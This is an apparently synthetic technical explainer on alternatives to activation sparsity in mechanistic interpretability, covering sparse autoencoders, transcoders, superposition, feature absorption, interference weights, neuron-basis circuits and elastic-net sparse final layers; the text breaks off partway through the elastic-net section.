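# Alternatives to activation sparsity as constraints for interpretable neural networks

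## Activation sparsity and what else can be constrained

A neural network is a long calculation whose numerical settings come from training rather than a programmer. Its developers can look up every number in it and still be unable to explain why it gives a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations by working out which steps the network carries out. A large network has too many numbers to inspect one by one, so most methods assume what a simple explanation looks like and impose that assumption as a constraint. The usual constraint is activation sparsity, which means that the explanation draws on many internal features but only a few are active on any one input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes methods based on activation sparsity as the most popular way to take a network apart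 without a list of concepts to look for. Other researchers constrain something else, such as the weights, the design of the network or the dependence of one feature on another.

### What a layer computes

Data passes through a network as a list of numbers, a vector, and each layer turns one vector into another. In a simple layer every output number belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. For the whole layer this is

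$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and the matrix $W$ holds one row of weights per neuron. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The vectors $x$ and $y$ are activations, and they change with every input.

Most language models are transformers, which organise their layers around a shared vector. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own such vector, the residual stream. A layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which applies neurons of the kind above to one token at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

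$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

with one term for each attention head $h$. (The heads also take in the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) Since every sublayer adds its output to the stream, the stream is a running total of everything computed so far. Its individual coordinates are the residual channels. An MLP neuron takes its inputs from these channels and adds its output back to them through a second matrix of weights.

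### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads. If all neurons were like this, we could explain a network one neuron at a time.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to a feature that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.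 Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Researchers therefore usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. A single neuron is a special case. The activation vector is then the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. Word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words, gave an early example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" leads to the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. Researchers have not settled what should count as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weigh three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing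 to any.

### Superposition

Treating features as directions helps explain polysemantic neurons. In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, if it tolerates some overlap between them. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, those that overlap with it look slightly active as well.

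Elhage and colleagues study this in a network small enough to work through by hand. It squeezes a vector $x$ of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

When a network has five features to represent in a two-dimensional $h$ and the features are active most of the time, it learns to store the two most important ones at right angles and drop the rest. As the features become rarer, the network stores more of them, first in pairs that point in opposite directions and later in other arrangements.

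One such shape is a regular pentagon, with the features numbered in order around it and 72 degrees between neighbours. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Projecting $h$ back onto the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves feature 1 at 0.69 and sets the rest to zero. Now let features 1 and 3 be active together. Their directions add up to a short vector that points along feature 2, so the same steps return only feature 2, which was inactive. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together in this way, which is what activation sparsity assumes.

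It also explains polysemantic neurons, since a neuron that lies partly along several feature directions will respond to all of them. Olah and colleagues saw something close to this between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, and the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

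Overlap between features also affects the connections between them. In the toy network, the matrix $W^{\top}W$ gives the effective connection from every input feature to every output feature. If the network copied its input perfectly, this matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the pentagon's off-diagonal entries are 0.31 and −0.81. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls entries like these interference weights, because they arise from overlap and do nothing useful for the network. They are hard to separate from useful connections afterwards, because in realistic cases a useful connection can be as small as a spurious one.

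Researchers still debate how much of this holds in large models. The toy networks show that superposition can occur, but Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true of real networks or only a convenient way to study them.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a network stores rare features as overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions by searching for a set that reproduces the activations with few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small network of its own. The researcher first runs the model on a large amount of text and records the activation vector $x$, of length $d$, at one chosen place. An encoder turns $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

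$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Each of the $n$ entries of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent stands for. Usually $n$ is much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder, and leaves the model under study alone, so as to minimise

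$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the other is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. With more latents than dimensions, many different vectors $z$ reproduce the same $x$, so the sparsity penalty is needed to select one of them.

The penalty uses the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, although the quantity of interest is the L0 norm, the number of nonzero entries. For the vector (0, 3, 0, −1), L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. L0 is hard to train on because a small change to a nonzero entry, such as from 3 to 2.9, leaves the count at 2 and gives the training procedure no direction to move in. L1 falls smoothly as entries shrink, and it drives many of them to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the entries that should stay nonzero. If a single latent has to reproduce a value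 $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so every active latent comes out too small.

Gao and colleagues avoid the shrinkage with a top-k rule. The encoder computes all the latents, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This fixes L0 in advance. A later variant, BatchTopK, keeps the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ activation vectors, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rule in full; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the latents kept for an input no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

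To interpret a trained dictionary, a researcher collects the inputs on which a latent is most active and looks for what they have in common. A latent is a unit of the dictionary, and the separate term is useful because a latent may not match a feature the model uses.

An SAE describes the activations at one place. It does not describe how the model gets from one place to the next. Between the latents before an MLP and those after it lie all the neurons of that MLP, each with its own ReLU or similar function, so the effect of one latent on another changes from input to input. A transcoder deals with this by replacing the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues give it the same form as an SAE,

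$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

but train it to match the MLP's output in place of its own input, with the loss $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The gain is a simple formula for connections. The direct contribution of latent $i$ in one transcoder to latent $j$ in a later one is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $d_i$ is the decoder column of the former and $e_j$ the encoder row of the latter. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights.

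Each transcoder of this kind replaces one layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also describes cross-layer transcoders, which take the input of one MLP and learn to predict its contributions to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

### Circuits, Jacobians, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. For example, the car detector in InceptionV1 combines window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom. Researchers choose how fine the units are. Some treat an entire attention head as one unit, while *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses single neurons and channels as units and counts every nonzero weight between them as a connection.

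The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. It records how much each output would change if one nudged each input. For the function that takes $(a, b)$ to $(3a, ab)$, it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ b & a \end{pmatrix},$$

and the zero means that the top output does not depend on $b$. The bottom row changes with the input, so a Jacobian is in general a local description. For a ReLU layer it has an easy form: the row of a neuron that is active on the input equals that neuron's row of weights, and the row of an inactive neuron is all zeros. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, treat near-zero entries as missing connections, which makes a sparse Jacobian a stand-in for a sparse graph of dependencies.

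Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. Researchers can set the part's activation to zero or freeze it at its average over many inputs. For example, a neuron whose output is always close to 5 carries almost no information about the input. Freezing it at 5 changes almost nothing, but setting it to zero may disrupt all the layers after it.

A description can match a network's output and still be wrong about how the network computes it. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the described computation is the one the network performs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which return the same sorted list by different steps. He ties the concern to the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and a poor choice of features makes that description awkward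 but not false. A transcoder replaces the computation with another one, and the two can agree on every input tested but differ on new ones.

### Activation, circuit and weight sparsity

Leo Gao, the first author of the 2024 paper on SAEs and of the 2025 paper on weight-sparse transformers, separates three requirements that the word "sparse" tends to blur:

- Activation sparsity: each feature is active on few inputs.
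- Circuit sparsity: most features have no connection to most other features.
- Weight sparsity: most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero.

Activation sparsity does not imply circuit sparsity. A latent that is active on one token in ten thousand may still be connected to every latent in the next layer. The graph can be dense even on a single token. Farnik and colleagues use a setting with 32 active latents before an MLP and 32 after it, which gives 1,024 possible influences between them, and no term in an ordinary SAE's loss pushes any of these towards zero. Using only a few weights at a time is not weight sparsity either. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, but Gao and colleagues class it as dense because almost all of its weights are nonzero.

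A network can also have sparse circuits and dense weights. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), and suppose that it doubles the former and leaves the latter as it is. Each feature then affects only itself, which is as sparse as a circuit can be. The weight matrix is nevertheless

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

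without a single zero, because the features do not line up with the neurons. Finding the sparse circuit here means finding the right directions first.

Weight sparsity removes that search by taking the neurons and residual channels as the features. A connection between a neuron and a channel is then a nonzero weight, so setting most weights to zero removes most connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts the number of connections per neuron in the thousands for an ordinary network and at a few dozen for a weight-sparse one. This directly ensures that the interactions are few and leaves no interference weights to filter out, but such models are very expensive to train.

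The implication holds only for that choice of features. If a researcher trained an SAE on a weight-sparse model and used the SAE's latents as the features, each latent could mix many neurons, and the connections between latents could be dense again. The definition also does not guarantee that a neuron with few connections represents one recognisable property.

### Constraints on the model and constraints on its description

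Activations are one of several things a constraint can act on. Some of the main alternatives change the model itself, and others change only how people describe it.

| What the constraint acts on | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer weights | Each output depends on few of the features in the last hidden layer | The model, in its last layer only |
| All weights | Most entries of every weight matrix are exactly zero | The model, during training |
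| Architecture | The network contains only kinds of parts that people can follow, such as separate modules or the steps of a simple program | The model, from before training |
| Jacobian | Each output latent depends on few input latents | The description: a pair of SAEs trained on a fixed model |
| Parts of the weights | The weights are a sum of simple parts, and each input needs few of them | The description of a fixed model |

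Constraining training produces a different model from the one people already use, and it may perform worse. If the constraint works, though, the explanation can refer directly to the model's own weights. Constraining the description instead leaves the model and its performance unchanged, but the description may be simple because the method forces it to be, not because the model is built that way.

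Activation sparsity can fall on either side of this line. Bricken and colleagues first tried to impose it during training, in the extreme case allowing only one active neuron at a time, but gave up the approach after a simple calculation. In it, four features A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token, while the model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. The argument depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, so it does not carry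 over to an SAE, which trains on squared error. This is one reason why activation sparsity became mainly a constraint on descriptions. The argument also does not settle what happens when the weights are constrained instead.

Some methods fall on both sides of the division. Removing a trained model's smallest weights and then training it further to recover lost performance produces a new model that keeps much of the old one. Gao and colleagues also train a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary dense one, with learned maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. The sparse model is a network in its own right and, if the maps are accurate, also a description of the dense one.

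## Why sparse activations may not reveal how a network computes

An SAE constrains only the description of a trained model, and neither its reconstruction loss nor its sparsity penalty depends on what later layers do with the activations. The sparsest description of a layer may therefore differ from the one that matches the network's computation.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

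Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, give the general argument. They distinguish the features of the activations, which describe the statistical patterns in one layer as compactly as possible, from the features of the model, which make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Their argument has two premises:

1. Activations contain patterns that later layers never use, and the units that later layers do use need not stand out in the activations.
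2. A method that decomposes one layer in isolation has no information about later layers.

They conclude that such a method will probably find features of the activations, and that circuits built from these may look tangled even if the network's own structure is simple. To see why, suppose two networks produce identical activations at some layer but differ in everything after it. An SAE trained on that layer would be the same for both. If the two networks use different features, the SAE must be wrong about at least one of them.

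Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, so that two are active on every input. It could also have one for each combination, so that only one is active. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. A penalty on the number of active latents is lower for the combinations, and so is the L1 penalty. If colour and shape have perpendicular directions of length 1, the L1 penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with a single latent whose direction also has length 1. This can reverse when many features are active at once, since three colours and three shapes make nine pairs but only six separate features. Even then, the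 network may be using the less sparse version.

In another example, a layer of ten ReLU neurons can approximate $x^2$ for a single number $x$ if the output weights combine the ten activations in the right proportions. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space then matters to the rest of the network, and the other activity in the layer is a by-product of the calculation. Training an SAE doesn't favour this direction, because only the output weights single it out. A researcher could find it by looking at those weights, but this becomes much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons calculates 80,000 such functions with ten neurons each, since the average neuron then takes part in 20 of them.

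Premise 2 holds for a plain SAE by definition, and the examples show that premise 1 *can* hold, but not how often it does in trained language models. The post has no knockdown argument, as was conceded in the discussion below it. Some readers proposed changing a latent's activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. This catches latents that have no effect, but a latent that merely points in roughly the same direction as a real feature will also pass. And if the check requires later layers, the activations alone were not enough.

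Other readers defended SAEs as tools for discovery. Someone who learns that a model represents red squares has found something they may not have known to look for, even if the model handles red and square separately. They couldn't learn this from the weights alone, just as they couldn't learn what A and B are from the weights of a classifier that separates them. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that one could defend individual neurons in the same way, since neurons represent the activations without any error. This answer seems right if the goal is to describe circuits, but it is weaker if the goal is to find unknown concepts, because a latent with a readable meaning is useful for that even when it is the wrong unit of computation.

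Transcoders use activations from two places in the network, but they can still misrepresent what happens between them. If the activations lie along a curve and an MLP only rotates the space, a transcoder will learn separate latents for different parts of the curve, as though the MLP treated those parts differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest remedies including a sparsity penalty on the connections between features in different layers and a decomposition of the weights.

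### Readable latents in random networks

If SAEs pick up structure that comes from the data, they should find readable latents even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of the trained models and of three versions with random weights. In two versions, they replaced each trained weight matrix with a random one of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained token embeddings, and the other randomized them too. The third version was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

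To score a latent, the researchers had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explain when the latent is active. The same model was then shown passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE this way. At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The trained and randomised models' scores were further apart in the smallest models.

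Heap and colleagues also found that latents in trained and randomised models differ in how many different tokens they respond to. In trained models, this number grows from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and this did not change with depth. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to explain, but even an untrained network can have one. If a layer's input is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$, even a random one, gives a sparse sum of new directions with the same features active.

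The experiment therefore undermines the inference from "this latent has a good explanation" to "the network learned this feature". Heap and colleagues' measure of token spread suggests that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline, and Farnik and colleagues test sparse Jacobians in a similar way.

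### Computing with more features than neurons

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stores features in superposition but hardly computes with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a network can also compute new features in superposition, using far fewer neurons than there are new features. Given $m$ features that are each on or off, their task is to compute the AND of every pair, meaning whether both are on. The direct method uses one neuron for each pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

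Their construction shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, which includes any given feature with probability $p$. Every connection has a weight of 1 and each neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. The average output of all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B indicates whether both are active.

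Suppose $p = 0.1$. If only A and B are on, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average is 1. If A is on and B is off, each neuron outputs the number of other active features in its subset, so the average is about 0.1 times the total number of other active features. With one other feature active, the average is about 0.1, which is close enough to zero. With 20 others active, it is about 2, and the method wrongly detects an AND. The construction therefore needs sparse inputs, and Hänni and colleagues assume that far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons.

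Under that assumption, the network needs far fewer neurons. If each feature has its own input, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the inputs are already in superposition, the single-layer theorem shows that the number grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ (the paper's abstract has $m^{2/3}$), compared with $m^2/2$ for the direct method. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) adds lower bounds, which limit how far this compression can go.

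Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with *random* weights represents all the pairwise ANDs, meaning that for each pair some weighted sum of the neurons comes close to the right answer. Later layers don't have to use any of these ANDs. A researcher could therefore find a direction that tracks "in French and about law" well, even though the model doesn't rely on it. Hänni and colleagues warn that a model may not use many of the features that SAEs identify. Their theorem provides a mechanism for Chughtai and Bushnaq's first premise and makes the results on random transformers less surprising.

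The construction also suggests a reason to constrain weights. With 1,000 features and $p = 0.1$, a neuron has about 100 nonzero input weights and takes part in about 4,950 ANDs, none of which it represents by itself. A tight limit on nonzero weights per neuron would rule out this many inputs, whereas a limit on active features allows them and even helps the construction work. This is an inference from one construction, and the paper does not prove that sparse weights prevent superposition. The proofs cover on-off features in very large networks, and they show which weights could compute the ANDs, but training may find different weights. Hänni and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

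### Latents that depend on the dictionary

If SAEs recovered the features a model uses, SAEs of different sizes should agree, except on features the smaller ones have no room for. Bricken and colleagues found that they don't quite agree. One of their SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm as long as people can recognise what each of the new latents represents.

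*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a worse variant, which occurs when one feature implies another. For example, if a token is the word "short", it also starts with S. If each feature had its own latent, both would be active on "short". The SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the S direction to the latent for "short" and keeping the S latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction remains perfect, but the S latent now has an exception that nobody would guess from the examples that activate it.

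In a toy setting with four perpendicular features that occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four features. In data where feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present.

Chanin and colleagues found the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, when the task was to name the first letter of a word. The main S latent, in layer 3, detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. It is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction is about a fifth as similar to the S direction as the main S latent's, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much S information. Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the letter far more than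 ablating any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it.

Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. No SAE matched a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. This is better evidence than the example of coloured shapes, because the sparsity penalty visibly distorts latents in real models. Absorption could be less common for other concepts, though, because first letters form an unusually strict hierarchy in which every word implies its first letter.

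In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they captured something the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there, but they could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE. The researchers also trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a large one, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

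Small dictionaries are thus incomplete, and large ones contain combinations of simpler parts. An even larger dictionary may not solve both problems. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can compute with a number of features around the square of its dimension. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, that is about 590,000 features, six times the size of the largest dictionary in the comparison. A dictionary that large could also contain many more combinations.

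Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a network has one correct set of units. They still consider SAEs useful, and advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is workable for finding concepts but awkward for describing a mechanism, because the choice of dictionary changes the circuit.

### A replacement with a different mechanism

Olah demonstrates how a transcoder can become unfaithful with a layer that returns the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

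$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learns these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeats one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, many times. When it makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder acquires an extra latent that contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. To see what this does, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. For $x = p$ the latent has strength 3 − 2 = 1 and outputs $p$, which is the right answer. One latent has done the work of three, while the latents for the three coordinates shift so that they stay silent on $p$. The same saving explains the blue square and the word "short". When features often occur together, one latent for the combination costs less than several.

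The layer itself has no special treatment for $p$. On the three coordinates involved, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first input would raise only the first output in the layer, but it would raise all three in the transcoder, because every transcoder output depends on all three inputs.

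Olah found that the amount of memorisation depends on the product of the share of repeated data and the strength of the sparsity penalty. If either is absent, the extra latent does not form. Text collections contain plenty of repetition, so these conditions could easily arise in practice. But language models also memorise some of that text, in which case a latent of this kind would be accurate. The toy model shows one way a transcoder can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often real ones do.

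As a remedy Olah tests Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Full Jacobians are expensive to calculate, so he multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. This asks for an accurate Jacobian, which is a different demand from asking for a sparse one. The memorising latent disappears, although the latents for the three coordinates remain slightly off.

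Training can satisfy the Jacobian-matching penalty with latents that have large weights and very negative biases, so they change the Jacobian but are barely active. A perfect match may also be the wrong target, because a network's true Jacobian includes the effects of superposition. If ten neurons together represent one feature, they also respond to parts of other features, and Olah would not want a transcoder to copy those responses.

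### Connections that do nothing useful

Even if the features are right, interference weights could make the connections between them misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices between each pair of units, such as an input token and a possible next token, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights". All of these pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so they cannot all vary independently.

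They measured two properties of these weights. Helpfulness is the rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's influence on the predictions, whether good or bad:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens and the variance weights each token by its predicted probability $p$. A large boost to a token that was never plausible therefore counts for little.

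In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token before the final "E" is "IN", and its largest direct connection is to "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this connection has is harmful. The connection to "E" is smaller but ranks second by effectiveness. A poor dictionary can't explain this, because these connections run directly from tokens to tokens.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so no size cutoff separates them. Large weights are sometimes meaningful. For example, the strongest connections of a latent for Chinese text lead to pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness separates helpful from harmful weights better than size does. The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raises the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms). Helpful and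 harmful weights remain mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range.

Although the transcoder's activity is sparse, the connections left after this pruning are still far from sparse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.4% of all the virtual weights, or about 8 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that removing interference will not by itself produce a sparse model, and that the units need to change.

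### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are one alternative set of units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They compared neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B, on a task where the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject ("The parents *are*"). For each kind of unit, they estimated how much each unit influenced the choice, kept the most influential ones and froze the rest at their averages. They call the units they kept a circuit, which is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb as strongly as before, and complete if freezing the circuit instead removes the preference.

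Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. They used RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation and then calculates a single gradient. About 200 neurons then scored almost perfectly on both measures, so at least part of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from the method of comparison.

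This weakens the case for SAEs as a basis for circuits, since neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. It is compatible with Hänni and colleagues, who expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to have few features confined to a handful of neurons, because features could still be spread across many of the 200 neurons used for one grammatical distinction.

A circuit with few neurons can also be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Some neurons do have clear roles, since the researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions by rescaling a single neuron. But they still consider reasonably comprehensive circuits too large for a person to interpret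 easily. When they selected connections as well as neurons for the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

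## Sparse weights in the final layer

A network can be trained to have fewer connections, and the last layer is the easiest place to start. In a classifier this layer is linear, so the score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, plus a bias. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the rest of a trained network fixed and replace only this layer with one in which most weights are zero. The features the new layer selects from are still the individual neurons of the last hidden layer.

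ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 neurons feeding into its final layer. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so an ordinary final layer has about two million weights and every class depends on all 2,048 neurons.

### The elastic net

To fit the new layer, Wong and colleagues use the elastic net, a method from statistics that penalises both the L1 norm of the weights and their squares (the L2 penalty). For a single output and squared error, it minimises

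$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \beta_0 - x_i^{\top}\beta\right)^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

Here $x_i$ holds the neurons' activations on example $i$, $y_i$ is the target, $\beta$ holds the weights and $\beta_0$ is the bias. The activations are rescaled so that each neuron has mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier has one set of weights per class and uses cross-entropy instead of squared error.

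The parameter $\lambda$ sets the total strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ divides it between the two norms. The L1 part makes some weights exactly zero. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) notes that the L1 penalty alone tends to keep one of a group of correlated inputs and drop the rest. The L2 part spreads the weight among them instead, and Breheny's *Stability and the elastic net* shows that two identical inputs always get equal weights. Without the L2 part, an explanation that includes only one of two near-duplicate neurons could easily have included the other instead.

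If the inputs are uncorrelated, each weight has its own solution. Let $z$ be the weight that the fit would give without a penalty. Then

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda\alpha,\,0)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}.$$

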